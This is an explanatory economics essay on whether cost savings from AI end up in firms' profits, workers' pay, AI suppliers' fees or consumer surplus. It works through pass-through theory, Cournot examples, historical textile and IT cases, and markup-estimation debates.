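# Whether AI productivity gains appear in corporate profits or in consumer surplus

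## What does it mean for profits or consumers to receive a productivity gain?

In 2026 a number of commentators took flat profit margins outside the big technology companies as a sign that AI was not yet paying off. That inference assumes that firms keep at least part of the saving when a technology makes production cheaper. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something may keep the saving as profit, or it may end up passing the saving to its customers through lower prices, to its employees through higher pay, or to the technology's supplier through fees. The technology works equally well in each case, but only a saving that the firm keeps adds to its profit.

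Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, is the most persistent of the commentators. In February, he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that he saw "no signs of AI in profit margins or earnings expectations" outside the Magnificent Seven, a nickname for Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. In October he wrote of "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech", as reported in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He focuses on what he calls the S&P 493, the S&P 500 index of large American companies without those seven. Its profit margins stayed around 10% from early 2023 to early 2026, according to *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype* (Rogelberg, 2026). His argument assumes that productivity gains show up in profits. *Are the AI Boom’s Benefits a Big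 Tech Monopoly?* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) makes this assumption explicit, saying that productivity gains "eventually need to show up in earnings".

Some of Slok's opponents share part of that premise. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, told clients in October that AI investment would ultimately raise productivity and "economywide profits". By contrast, DeLong (2026), in *Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy*, expects huge capital spending, tiny measured gains in GDP, and a benefit that goes mostly to users and does not appear in the national accounts.

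### The terms

*Productivity* is output relative to inputs. If a bakery makes 1,000 loaves in 100 hours of work one week and in 80 hours the next, its labour productivity rises from 10 loaves an hour to 12.5. *Total factor productivity* is output relative to all inputs combined, including labour, flour and ovens, so it may not improve if the bakery saves those 20 hours by wasting a lot of flour.

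The bakery's *marginal cost* is the cost of one more loaf, say $3 for flour, energy and a baker's time. Its *fixed costs*, which are rent, the oven lease and the manager's salary, total $1,500 a week however many loaves it sells. If it sells 1,000 loaves a week at $5 each, its revenue is $5,000. *Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after subtracting only the direct cost of the goods sold, here $3,000, so it is 40%. *Net margin* is the share left after subtracting every cost. The bakery has $500 left, so its net margin is 10%. (From here on, "margin" alone means net margin.) The *markup* is price divided by marginal cost, here $5 over $3, or about 1.67. The markup can be this high while the margin is only 10% because the difference between price and marginal cost also has to cover fixed costs.

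A customer who would have paid $8 for a loaf but pays $5 has a *consumer surplus* of $3. The bakery's *producer surplus* is its revenue minus the variable cost of making the bread. That comes to $2 a loaf, or $2,000 a week, of which $1,500 covers fixed costs and $500 is profit.

### One saving, four recipients

Suppose a firm sells a service for $100 a unit. Each unit takes three hours of labour at $30 an hour, or $90, and the firm has no other costs, so it earns $10 a unit. An AI system then does 18 minutes of the work on each unit, which reduces the labour to 2.7 hours and its cost by $9, to $81. The table shows the outcome if the $9 goes to each of the four parties that might receive it.

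| Who receives the $9 | Price | Unit cost | Profit per unit | Net margin | Units per 100 hours | Revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $90 | $10 | 10% | 33.3 | $33.33 |
| The firm | $100 | $81 | $19 | 19% | 37.0 | $37.04 |
| Customers, through a lower price | $91 | $81 | $10 | 11% | 37.0 | $33.70 |
| Workers, through higher wages | $100 | $90 | $10 | 10% | 37.0 | $37.04 |
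| The AI seller, through its fee | $100 | $90 | $10 | 10% | 37.0 | $37.04 |

In all four outcomes, the firm makes 11% more units per hour of work, but its profit rises only if it keeps the saving. When customers receive the saving, the profit margin rises from 10% to 11%, but only because the price falls while profit stays at $10. When workers receive it, their pay rises from $30 to $33.33 an hour.

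In the AI seller's row, the firm's labour productivity rises but its total factor productivity does not, because the firm now uses $9 worth of the AI service as an input. If the service costs the seller only $1 to supply, the other $8 is a real gain to the economy and appears in the seller's accounts. Ricoh, a digital services company, had a similar but rougher experience when it handed insurance-claims paperwork to AI. Rogelberg, citing research by Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, reports that the division's productivity eventually tripled. Meanwhile, the company had paid about $500,000 to outside consultants and $200,000 a month in AI fees, and the work had cost three times as much as doing it by hand.

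The last column of the table matters because Slok cites not only margins but also inflation-adjusted revenue per worker, which is flat across the S&P 493. In the example, revenue per hour rises by 11% if the firm, the workers or the AI seller takes the $9, but by only 1% if customers do, because the lower price nearly cancels the extra units sold per hour. Adjusting for inflation corrects this only if the adjustment uses the price of the firm's own product. With a general price index, a firm that gives its whole saving to customers looks almost the same on both of Slok's measures as a firm that got nothing from AI. His third piece of evidence is harder to dismiss. According to his note, the San Francisco Fed's estimate of total factor productivity, which corrects for how intensively firms use their staff and equipment, also shows no lift from AI.

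The table leaves out any change in sales. A price of $91 would attract people who were unwilling to pay $100. The firm would earn $10 on each of them too, so its total profit could grow while its profit per unit stayed the same. In practice, the four recipients also share the savings, often unevenly and over several years.

### Why consumer surplus goes unrecorded

A customer who would have paid $120 for a unit gets a surplus of $20 at a price of $100 and $29 at a price of $91. Nobody's accounts record this surplus, because they include the price paid but not the most the customer would have paid. If the price falls from $100 to $91, the customer's $9 gain appears on the firm's income statement as a $9 fall in revenue from that sale.

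GDP adds up a country's output at market prices, so it includes the $91 and leaves out the $29. Statisticians recover part of the gain when they divide revenue by a price index, the *deflator*, to estimate quantities. If the index reflects the fall from $100 to $91, they will correctly find that the firm made as many units in fewer hours. If the workers use the spare hours to make something else, GDP includes that output as well. But a saving may reach customers as quicker answers or fewer mistakes at the same price, and then the deflator changes only if statisticians adjust it for quality. A new product that is free hardly registers in GDP at all. A July article in Fortune (2026) described a possible future in which AI's payoff "evaporates into cheaper, more abundant, less valuable output", though buyers of that output would not see the gain as lost.

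Economists can estimate consumer surplus by asking people how much money they would need to give something up. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, uses the example of giving up coffee for a month in exchange for $10, $100 or $200. Someone who gives up coffee also stops paying for it, so the answer measures its value to them minus its price. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 2,000 American adults this question about AI chatbots in March 2026, offering each person one random amount between $1 and $500. Plotting the share who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average surplus, $124.50 a month. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year. For comparison, they put worldwide consumer revenue from these products at about $14.2 billion.

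The $172 billion is a rough estimate. The survey's choices were hypothetical, and the median user would have accepted about $11, so a minority with very high valuations accounts for most of the total. The calculation also probably leaves out some value, because it stops at $500 and 12% of respondents turned down even that amount. The estimate covers what people gain from using a chatbot themselves, whereas Slok's argument concerns a different surplus, which would include savings on a cheaper insurance policy from an insurer that uses AI.

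### The same argument about computers

Economists had a similar dispute over business computing. Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1994), in *The Three Faces of IT Value*, argued that much of the confusion came from conflating whether computers raise productivity, whether they raise profits, and whether they create value for consumers. They studied all three questions using data on computer spending at 367 large American firms from 1988 to 1992. Computers raised output, with a gross return of about 87% a year on an extra dollar of computer capital, but had no detectable effect on return on assets or return on equity. The estimated value to consumers was $4.1 billion in 1990.

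The standard explanation comes from the economics of competition. If any firm can enter an industry and buy the same computers, all of them will buy computers, prices will fall, and none will earn unusual profits from having them. Firms keep a gain only where something keeps rivals out, such as patents, economies of scale or a product that others cannot match. Banks installed cash machines that every competitor could also install, so customers gained a great deal and the banks earned little extra profit. AI seems to fit this account well, since so many adopters rent the same few models.

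The evidence is weaker than the theory in two ways. If the productivity estimate was right, computers should have added about 0.7 percentage points to a firm's return on assets, but the standard error of the profit test was 0.95 points. Hitt and Brynjolfsson acknowledge that the test could therefore have missed an increase of exactly the expected size. They also calculated the consumer gain from firms' demand for computers, not from what customers paid, relying on the theory that a competitive industry passes such gains on to its customers. *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare*, which puts the value to consumers at roughly three times what businesses spent on IT, also works from the demand curve for IT. This research shows that productive technology and flat profits can go together, but it does not establish that customers received the gains that did not appear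 in profits.

### Four situations

For AI, we distinguish four situations. "Adopters" are firms that use AI to produce other goods and services, and "sellers" are firms that supply models, chips and computing.

- AI is weak, or adopters hardly use it. Costs do not fall and there is nothing to share out. Slok's view is a version of this, though in July he blamed slow adoption more than poor technology: regulation, data protection and the labour of fitting AI into existing work.
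- AI is strong and competition passes the gain on to customers. Adopters' prices fall, or their service improves, and their margins stay about where they were. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, predicted this on an earnings call in January 2026, saying that efficiency from AI "will eventually be passed on to the customer" and going on to list the bank's financial-technology rivals, in the account given by PYMNTS's *JPMorgan’s Dimon Bets on Tech and AI as Apple Card Buildout Begins*. That is a forecast from an executive with every reason to make it, and Dimon added that AI was not yet "a big driver".
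- AI is strong and adopters keep the gain. Their costs fall, their prices do not, and their margins rise. Hatzius's forecast of higher economywide profits needs either this or a gain that stays with the sellers.
- AI is strong and its sellers keep the gain. Adopters produce more per hour but pay away the saving in fees. Slok (2026), in *The buyers of AI are still waiting for the payoff*, found the effects of the boom only in "the sellers' margins, not the buyers'", which is the pattern this situation would produce.

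Adopters' margins stay flat in three of the four cases. Workers can take a share of the gain in any of the three cases where AI is strong, which affects the margin just as it would if the money had gone to customers or sellers.

Rising profits at AI sellers do not establish a productivity gain either, because firms may buy AI that does not work. The buyers' margins are more informative. If the firm in the example pays $9 a unit for a system that saves no labour, its unit cost rises to $99 and its profit falls to $1. Heavy spending on useless AI should therefore reduce adopters' margins. Slok reports that the S&P 493 "is spending heavily on AI" and that its margins are flat. Either AI is saving these companies roughly what it costs them, or the spending is still too small relative to their revenue to affect their margins, or accountants are spreading it over several years, as they do with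 equipment.

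## What decides how much of a cost saving reaches customers?

Economists worked out who ends up with a cost saving by studying taxes. A tax of $9 a unit raises a firm's unit cost by $9, and an AI system that saves $9 of labour per unit lowers it by $9, so the same analysis applies with the sign reversed. *Pass-through, welfare, and incidence under imperfect competition* (Adachi and Fabinger, 2022) gives cost-cutting technology as one example of a change that works like a tax. It builds on *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2013), which extended the theory of taxes from perfectly competitive markets to monopolies and industries with a few large firms.

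The *pass-through rate*, ρ, is the change in price for each dollar of change in unit cost. If a $9 saving lowers the price by $7.20, ρ is 0.8, or 80%. The *incidence*, I, is the customers' gain divided by the firms' gain. If I is 2, customers get two-thirds of the combined gain.

The split between a firm and its customers doesn't depend on who receives the saving first, a result that Weyl and Fabinger trace to Fleeming Jenkin's work of 1871–72. Suppose AI leaves a tax-preparation firm's costs unchanged but saves each client $9 worth of time. Clients will now pay up to $9 more, and the price rises by (1 − ρ) × $9. If ρ is 80%, the price rises by $1.80 and clients keep $7.20, the same amount they would gain if the firm had saved the $9 and cut its price. The theory therefore also covers savings that reach customers as better service.

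### Competition, monopoly and the cases between

Under *perfect competition*, many small firms sell the same product and each takes the market price as given. If every firm's unit cost falls by $1, the price falls by ρ dollars. Customers gain ρ dollars on each unit they buy and firms keep the other 1 − ρ, so I = ρ/(1 − ρ). The extra units sold at the lower price add almost nothing to either side's gain, because in such a market the last unit costs about as much to make as its buyer will pay.

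The pass-through rate itself depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price:

ρ = 1/(1 + εD/εS)

Here εD, the elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, and εS, the elasticity of supply, is the percentage by which firms raise output in response to the same rise. When costs fall, firms want to sell more, and the price drops until buyers will take the extra output. If firms can expand easily, they keep undercutting one another until the price has fallen by nearly the whole saving, but if they can't expand, they have little extra to sell and the price barely moves. Whichever side responds less to price gets more of the gain. For example, if εD is 2, ρ is 80% when εS is 8 and 20% when εS is 0.5.

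A $1 cost saving gives a monopolist an extra $1 on every unit before it changes its price. It will then cut the price somewhat to sell more, but because it was already charging its most profitable price, a small change has almost no effect on profit, and its gain is still the full $1 a unit. Customers also gain ρ, the fall in price, on each unit, so I, the ratio of their gain to the monopolist's, equals ρ. The two gains add up to more than the saving because the monopolist had been holding output down, and it now makes some of the missing units, which buyers valued at more than they cost to make.

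For the cases between, Weyl and Fabinger use the *conduct parameter*, θ, which is the gap between price and marginal cost, as a fraction of the price, multiplied by the elasticity of demand. It runs from 0 under perfect competition to 1 under monopoly. Firms then gain 1 − (1 − θ)ρ on each unit, a weighted average of the 1 − ρ that competitive firms keep and the full $1 that a monopolist keeps, with θ as the weight on monopoly. Customers still gain ρ, so:

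I = ρ/(1 − (1 − θ)ρ)

If firms have any power over price, ρ also depends on the shape of the demand curve. A monopolist with constant marginal cost passes on half of a saving if the curve is a straight line, and more than the whole saving if the elasticity is the same at every price (125% for an elasticity of 5). Weyl and Fabinger suggest considering how much a product's value varies among buyers. A product that saves every buyer about the same amount of money is worth about the same to all of them, so nearly everyone who would buy it already does. A price cut would attract few others, so the seller will pass on little. Pass-through is higher for niche products that some people value far more than others do.

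Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2021), in a paper with the same main title, *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, corrected one part of this work. Weyl and Fabinger had modeled extra competition as a quantity of the product supplied from outside the market, and compared society's gain from it with the profit that existing firms lose. They also used outside supply to study firms that charge different groups different prices. The formulas they derived this way are correct only for the first small amount of outside supply or when the demand curve is a straight line. The formulas for ρ and I above do not rely on outside supply, so they are unaffected. The correction would matter for estimating how much society gains when AI helps new firms enter a market.

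### An example with one, four and nine firms

Suppose four identical firms provide the service from the earlier example, which sells for $100 a unit and costs $90 in labour. In *Cournot competition*, each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price adjusts until buyers purchase everything the firms produce. Suppose also that the price P is $140 minus $1 for every thousand units the firms sell in total each year.

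A firm that already sells q thousand units and adds another thousand receives the price P on each new unit but $1 less on each old one. It therefore expands until P − c = q, where c is its unit cost. At a price of $100 and a cost of $90, each firm sells 10,000 units and makes a profit of $100,000 a year. The four firms together sell 40,000 units, the amount buyers will take at that price.

With n firms, total output is n(P − c), and substituting this into the demand curve gives P = (140 + nc)/(n + 1). Each $1 cut in cost lowers the price by n/(n + 1) dollars, so ρ = n/(n + 1). The conduct parameter equals one firm's market share, θ = 1/n. The general formula then simplifies to I = n/2, so customers receive n/(n + 2) of the total gain. The table shows what happens when AI lowers every firm's unit cost from $90 to $81.

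| Number of firms | Price before | Price after | Pass-through rate | Customers' gain per year | Firms' gain per year | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $115.00 | $110.50 | 50% | $123,000 | $245,000 | 33% |
| 4 | $100.00 | $92.80 | 80% | $314,000 | $157,000 | 67% |
| 9 | $95.00 | $86.90 | 90% | $397,000 | $88,000 | 82% |

The customers' share is lower than the pass-through rate in every row because the firms also profit from the extra units they sell.

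*Does competition increase pass-through?* (Ritz, 2019) shows that more competition can reduce the share of a saving that firms pass on in lower prices when each extra unit costs more to make than the last. Suppose a perfectly competitive market and a monopoly both have straight-line demand with an elasticity of 2, and marginal cost rises by 2% for each 1% of extra output. Under Ritz's formula, the competitive market passes on 20% of a saving and the monopolist 25%, though customers get a fifth of the total gain in both. Competitive firms produce more, so rising costs affect them more and a saving lowers their price by less. The table is therefore a better guide to work that firms can expand by renting more computing than to work that needs more buildings or specialists.

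### One firm's saving and a whole industry's

The examples so far assume that every firm saves the $9. If only one of the four adopts AI, the price falls much less. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review written for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, notes that in Cournot competition the pass-through rate for a single firm's saving is the industry-wide rate divided by the number of firms. Here that is 80% divided by four, or 20%, so the price falls from $100 to $98.20. The adopter's profit rises from $100,000 to $296,000. Part of the increase comes from its rivals, whose profits drop to $67,000 each. Customers gain $74,000. In a perfectly competitive market, the adopter would be too small to affect the price and would keep the entire saving.

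When the other three firms copy the first adopter, the price falls to $92.80 and each firm earns $139,000, so the first adopter loses four-fifths of its extra profit. The other firms have little choice, because the last one to copy earns only $21,000 while it waits.

Now suppose the system costs each firm $60,000 a year, whatever its output. Every firm still does better by adopting it, however many of its rivals have. But once all four have adopted it, each makes a yearly profit of $79,000, down from $100,000 before the technology existed. Their profit margins have dropped from 10% to about 7%, and their customers are $314,000 a year better off.

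*Warren Buffett's 1985 Shareholder Letter* describes how competition passed cost savings on to customers in the textile industry. Berkshire Hathaway, which closed its mills that year, could repeatedly have bought machinery that would lower its variable costs. By standard tests of return on investment, these purchases usually looked better than putting the same money into its very profitable candy and newspaper businesses. But competitors in America and abroad were buying similar machinery, and "their reduced costs became the baseline for reduced prices industrywide". Buffett wrote that each company's investment made sense on its own but that together the investments cancelled out, though a mill that refused to invest would have fallen further behind.

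Burlington Industries, the largest American textile company, did invest, spending about $3 billion on plant and equipment between 1964 and 1985. Its split-adjusted share price was little higher at the end of that period than at the start, although consumer prices had more than tripled. Berkshire bought some of its looms for $5,000 each in 1981 and later sold them for scrap at $26 each.

Buffett's letter mentions lower prices but does not say outright that customers received the gain. His partner Charlie Munger did, in a talk that *Charlie Munger's Words of Elementary Worldly Wisdom* (2011) places at the University of Southern California's business school in 1994. Rough Type's *Elementary worldly wisdom* quotes him as saying that the advantages of such improvements "flow through to the customers", and applies the lesson to corporate spending on information technology. Munger also liked to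 tell the story of a new loom that was supposed to do twice the work of the old ones. In the version in Morningstar's *Charlie Munger on disruption and technology*, Buffett said he hoped it would not work, because if it did he would close the mill.

The case is better evidence about owners than about customers. Neither man measured how cloth prices changed, and Buffett blamed much of Berkshire's trouble on worldwide excess capacity and on foreign mills that paid a small fraction of the American minimum wage. Prices might have fallen substantially without the new machinery. The workers do not seem to have received the gain, since Buffett described them as poorly paid and their union as undemanding. Studies of other industries add only modest support. RBB Economics found some evidence that firms pass on industry-wide cost changes more fully than changes that affect only one firm, but it found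 few studies and no clear estimate of the difference.

AI savings probably fall somewhere between firm-specific and industry-wide. Adopters rent the same few models, so savings from what a model does unaided soon spread across the industry. But a rival may take years to reorganise a claims department around a model, so a firm that has already done so keeps that part of the saving for longer. Weyl and Fabinger show that firms as a group keep more of a saving when it mainly goes to those with the most power over price, which in Cournot competition are the firms with the largest market shares. If large companies save more from AI than small ones, less of the gain will reach customers than the table suggests.

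### Fixed costs, contracts and slow entry

Much of what companies hope to do with AI, such as writing software or preparing accounts, would reduce fixed costs, and firms have no immediate reason to pass those savings on. Suppose each of the four firms, before any AI, also spends $85,000 a year on its office, which leaves it a profit of $15,000. AI then cuts the office bill to $65,000 without changing the cost of a unit. Office costs do not appear in the rule P − c = q, so no firm changes its output, the price stays at $100, and each firm keeps the full $20,000. For the same reason, Weyl and Fabinger leave fixed costs out when they analyse a market with a given set of firms.

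Customers can still benefit if the higher profits attract a new competitor. Five firms would sell at $98.33 and earn about $69,400 each before paying for their offices. A fifth firm would have lost money when an office cost $85,000, but at $65,000 it makes $4,400. After it enters, customers gain about $68,000 a year, and each of the five firms makes less than each of the original four did before AI. A firm may also spend its saving on developing a better product, and customers then gain from higher quality. RBB Economics advises investigators to check how prices respond to fixed costs in each case, because firms sometimes pass them on.

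Entry also passes the rest of a saving in marginal cost on to customers. If office costs stay at $85,000 and AI takes $9 off every firm's unit cost, each firm's profit rises from $15,000 to $54,000. A fifth firm could then make about $12,000 by entering. When it does, the price falls from $92.80 to $90.83, slightly more than $9 below its original level, and each firm's profit falls to $12,000, less than before AI. How long the high profits last depends on how quickly a newcomer can get a licence, hire staff and persuade customers to switch. An economist who looked at profits soon after the firms adopted AI would think that they had kept much of the gain, while one who looked after the fifth firm entered might think that AI had achieved nothing.

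Prices can be slow to change even when the number of firms stays the same. If an outsourcing contract fixes the price for three years, the supplier keeps whatever AI saves on the work until the contract ends. Changing prices also costs money. British energy suppliers could change their standard household tariffs every month, but they usually do so less often. *Appendix 7.2*, an analysis of cost pass-through in that market, lists the costs of updating billing systems and informing customers, along with the risk to a supplier's reputation. Some studies find that firms respond differently to rising and falling costs in the short run, but according to RBB Economics, the difference does not last.

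A saving made early in a supply chain has to be passed on several times before it reaches customers. If a claims-processing company passes on 80% of its saving to an insurer, and the insurer passes on 80% of that to its policyholders, the policyholders receive 64 cents of each dollar saved, possibly after two contracts have come up for renewal.

### When workers or owners of a scarce input take the gain

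Suppose a city has a fixed number of surgeons who already work full weeks, and an AI system saves hospitals $900 of clerical work on each operation. The surgeons have no more time than before, so they perform the same number of operations. Patients and insurers are willing to pay as much as they did, so the price does not fall. The saving becomes producer surplus, which need not end up as profit. The example is an extreme case of low supply elasticity in the competitive formula. Ritz similarly shows that pass-through tends to zero as firms reach their capacity limit, because a change in cost then no longer changes output.

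At first the hospitals keep the $900. But each would now earn more by hiring a surgeon away from another hospital, and if they compete for surgeons, they will bid up surgeons' pay until it absorbs most of the saving. In the formulas, the $900 is part of the producers' gain whether a hospital or a surgeon receives it. If operating theatres were scarce instead of surgeons, their owners would take the gain. An AI seller with few rivals could also take it through its fee.

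The result depends on what the AI does. If it took over part of the surgeons' own work, surgeons would be less scarce, so the city could perform more operations and the price would fall. Patients would gain, and some of that gain might come out of surgeons' pay. Many other employers hire people with the skills of the hospitals' clerical staff, so hospitals don't need to pay these workers more when paperwork gets cheaper, and will probably employ fewer of them. Such workers may still win a share of the saving by bargaining, but only if their employer has a profit to share, which the textile mills seldom had.

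Shortages also end. Buffett wrote in the same letter that commodity businesses make good profits only when something fixes prices or when capacity is short, and that managers quickly add capacity when prospects improve and they can raise the money. A city can build operating theatres in a few years, but training a surgeon takes a decade or more, so surgeons would keep their share of the gain longer than the owners of the theatres would.

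## What can a profit margin or an estimated markup reveal when costs fall?

Outsiders can rarely observe a firm's unit costs, so they use the margins in its published accounts or an estimate of its markup to judge who received a cost saving. Both measures depend on how the firm sets prices as well as on how much it saves.

Suppose a firm sells 1,000 units a year at $100 each. Each unit has a direct cost of $60 and overhead of $30, leaving a profit of $10. AI then cuts the direct cost to $48. The table shows the result under three pricing rules if the firm still sells 1,000 units.

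| Pricing rule | Price | Direct cost | Overhead | Profit per unit | Gross margin | Net margin | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $60 | $30 | $10 | 40% | 10% | 1.67 |
| Price unchanged | $100 | $48 | $30 | $22 | 52% | 22% | 2.08 |
| Price falls by the full $12 | $88 | $48 | $30 | $10 | 45.5% | 11.4% | 1.83 |
| Constant percentage markup | $80 | $48 | $30 | $2 | 40% | 2.5% | 1.67 |

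If the firm doesn't change its price, it keeps the whole $12 saving, and its gross margin, net margin and markup all rise. If it cuts its price by $12, it keeps none of the saving, but all three still rise because the price is lower. The net margin rose for the same reason in the earlier example, when customers received the $9.

Suppose AI cuts a firm's direct cost from $60 to $48 a unit. If the firm always charges 1.67 times its direct cost, it lowers its price from $100 to $80, a cut $8 larger than its saving. Its profit nearly disappears unless it sells more. If every firm in the industry does the same and the lower price leads buyers to purchase 25% more from each, this firm's sales rise from 1,000 units a year to 1,250. Its revenue is then $100,000, its direct costs are $60,000 and its overhead is still $30,000, so it makes $10,000, a margin of 10%. These figures are all the same as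 before AI, although the firm produces a quarter more and its original customers save $20,000 a year, twice its profit.

Without extra sales, the firm would keep its 10% margin only by cutting its price from $100 to $86.67, a reduction of $13.33, which is more than the $12 it saved. An analyst should therefore expect a flat margin if customers receive slightly more than the whole saving, and also if there was no saving at all.

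The gross margin also depends on which costs AI reduces. If AI cuts overhead by $12 instead and the firm again lowers its price to $88, the net margin is still 11.4%, but the gross margin falls from 40% to 31.8%.

A saving of 12% of revenue is also far larger than most firms could expect from AI in its first few years. If AI saves $1 on a $100 product and the firm passes it all on, its net margin rises from 10% to 10.1%. If the firm keeps it all, the margin reaches 11%. A shift in interest rates or energy prices could easily hide either change.

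### How prices follow costs

A price can fall by a smaller percentage than cost even when customers receive every dollar of the saving. Under the dollar-for-dollar rule in the table, direct cost falls by 20% and the price by only 12%. Many studies of commodity costs have found that when costs rise by 10%, prices rise by less than 10%, even after a long time. Economists read this as incomplete pass-through, but firms following the dollar-for-dollar rule would produce the same pattern, so it does not show which pricing rule firms follow.

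Sangani (2024), in *Pass-Through in Levels and the Incidence of Commodity Shocks*, measured pass-through in cents instead of percentages. His main data come from petrol stations in Perth, Australia, where a government programme has recorded each station's price since 2001. Eight weeks after a $1 change in the wholesale price, the retail price had changed by 99 cents (standard error 4 cents). A 10% change in the wholesale price moved the retail price by only 9%, although fuel made up at least 98% of the stations' marginal cost. Stations in Canada, South Korea and the United States followed the same pattern.

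He then matched American retail prices for six foods to the prices of the commodities in them. After a year, a $1 change in the commodity cost had changed the price of frozen orange juice by 97 cents, coffee by 95, ground beef by 90, rice by 88, flour by 87 and sugar by 69. Only sugar's figure differs from a dollar by more than chance could explain. A 1% change in the commodity cost moved the six prices by 0.24% to 0.47%.

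Petrol stations with higher markups did not pass on more cents of a cost change than other stations did, although they would have if each station applied its own fixed percentage markup. Fixed percentage markups would also raise profits when costs rise. A station with a 5% markup would earn five cents a gallon when wholesale petrol costs $1 and ten cents when it costs $2. Drivers buy nearly as much petrol at the higher price, so the extra profit would have to raise stations' operating margins (profit before interest and tax, as a percentage of revenue) or attract new stations. In American data going back to the 1980s and 1990s, Sangani found that gross margins fell by about 0.4 percentage points for each 10% rise in the wholesale price, while operating margins and the number of stations showed no clear response. Gross margins also fell when costs rose in most of the 14 manufacturing industries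 that he could match to a commodity.

If the pattern holds when costs fall, an industry where AI lowers direct costs should show rising gross margins and nearly flat operating margins. Gross margins would then be a better sign of the saving than net margins, though they would provide little evidence of who received it.

Prices can be well above cost even when firms pass on cost changes in full. Earlier studies estimated markups of around 1.6 for coffee and rice, and Perth's petrol stations raised their margins from 2010 by tacitly coordinating prices, but cost changes still reached customers roughly cent for cent. Firms in these markets seem to add a fixed number of cents to their costs. Sangani considers several reasons, including the difficulty of shopping around and managers' rules of thumb, but does not settle on one.

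A price change of the same number of cents is a larger percentage of a cheap product's price than of an expensive one's. NBER's *When Input Prices Rise, Cheaper Varieties See Higher Inflation* (2026), a summary of Sangani's later work, reports that a 1% rise in coffee-bean costs raised the price of the cheapest fifth of coffee products by about 0.57% and of the most expensive fifth by 0.18%. If AI cut the cost of a basic service and a premium one by $12 each, and both sellers lowered their prices by $12, an economist looking at percentages could wrongly conclude that the premium seller had kept most of its saving.

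The evidence covers commodity costs that change for a whole industry, and Sangani sets aside whether prices respond differently to rises and falls in cost. AI, however, mostly saves labour. The economist Arthur Okun speculated in 1981 that firms pass on the cost of materials one for one but add a percentage markup to the cost of labour. If he was right, a saving on labour would lower prices by more than the saving, as in the constant-percentage row of the table. Sangani finds it hard to see why a firm would treat two parts of its marginal cost differently.

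*Markups and Cost Pass-through Along the Supply Chain* (Alvarez-Blaser, Cavallo and colleagues, 2025) uses a global manufacturer's own cost records, which economists rarely get. It matches the production costs and wholesale prices of about 2,000 of the company's household products to the prices online retailers charged for them between July 2018 and June 2023. In the United States, the average retail price was about three times the production cost. The manufacturer's price was a little over twice its cost, and retailers added roughly 40% to that.

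Retail prices rose by about 10% in 2022, but the ratio of retail price to production cost hardly moved. The manufacturer's markup jumped in late 2020 and fell in 2022, while retailers' markups fell and then rose. An analyst who saw only the retailers' accounts might have blamed their rising markups for inflation, even though the supply chain as a whole was charging about the same multiple of cost as before. A saving from AI could likewise raise a supplier's margin and lower its customer's, or the reverse, without changing what households pay.

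Pass-through depended on how many products a cost change affected. When costs rose across a whole product category, the manufacturer passed on 20 cents of each dollar immediately and all of it within six months. The combined effect on retail prices was complete after about five months. When the cost of a single product changed, the manufacturer's price did not respond detectably even after a year. This fits the theory that firms pass on industry-wide savings more fully than savings unique to one firm. But the evidence comes from a single manufacturer in a period when costs mostly rose.

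### Estimating a markup from a firm's inputs

Company accounts do not report the cost of one more unit, so economists mostly infer the markup with the *production approach*, which Robert Hall introduced in the 1980s and Jan De Loecker and Frederic Warzynski adapted to data on individual firms in 2012. Its central formula is

μ = β/s

Here μ is the markup and s is the share of revenue that the firm spends on some input it can adjust freely, such as materials. The *output elasticity*, β, is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of that input.

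Before AI, the firm in the table spends 60% of its revenue on direct inputs, so s is 0.6. Using 1% more of them costs $600. If output also rises by 1%, the extra goods are worth $1,000 at the current price, so each dollar's worth costs 60 cents to make and the markup is 1/0.6, or 1.67. If output rises by only 0.9%, the extra goods are worth $900 and the markup is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

The formula holds if the firm minimises its costs and can't influence the input's price. It requires no information about customers or rivals, so economists can apply it to thousands of firms at once. They can take s from company accounts, but they have to estimate β by comparing how inputs and output move across many firms. Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, call this markup a residual, because any error in β, in the accounts or in the assumptions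 ends up in μ.

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) contains the best-known results. It uses the accounts of listed American companies since 1955, with direct cost as the variable input, and estimates that the average markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The median firm's markup did not change. The increase came from firms whose markups were already high, and from sales moving towards such firms, mostly within industries. Over the same period, the average profit rate rose from 1% to 8%.

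### The dispute over rising American markups

James Traina objected in 2018 that markup estimates based on direct cost leave out selling and administrative expenses, which had become a larger share of firms' spending. When he counted these expenses as variable costs, most of the estimated increase in markups disappeared. But much of this overhead does not change with output, so counting all of it overstates marginal cost and makes markups look too low. De Loecker and colleagues acknowledged that overhead had risen but found that markups had risen by more.

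Susanto Basu and Chad Syverson, in separate articles in 2019, asked whether the estimates fit with what economists know about profits and economies of scale. Fernald and colleagues show that the markup, multiplied by one minus the share of revenue that is pure profit, equals the *scale elasticity*, the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more of every input. The scale elasticity was about 1.20 in 1980, when the markup was 1.21 and the profit share was 1%, and about 1.48 in 2016, when the markup was 1.61 and the profit share was 8%. If both sets of estimates are right, a typical dollar of sales in 2016 came from a firm that could get nearly 15% more output from 10% more of every input. Basu and Fernald had found in 1997 that the typical firm would get only about 10% more. An elasticity of 1.48 is possible for some firms with large fixed costs, such as software companies, but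 it seems high as an average.

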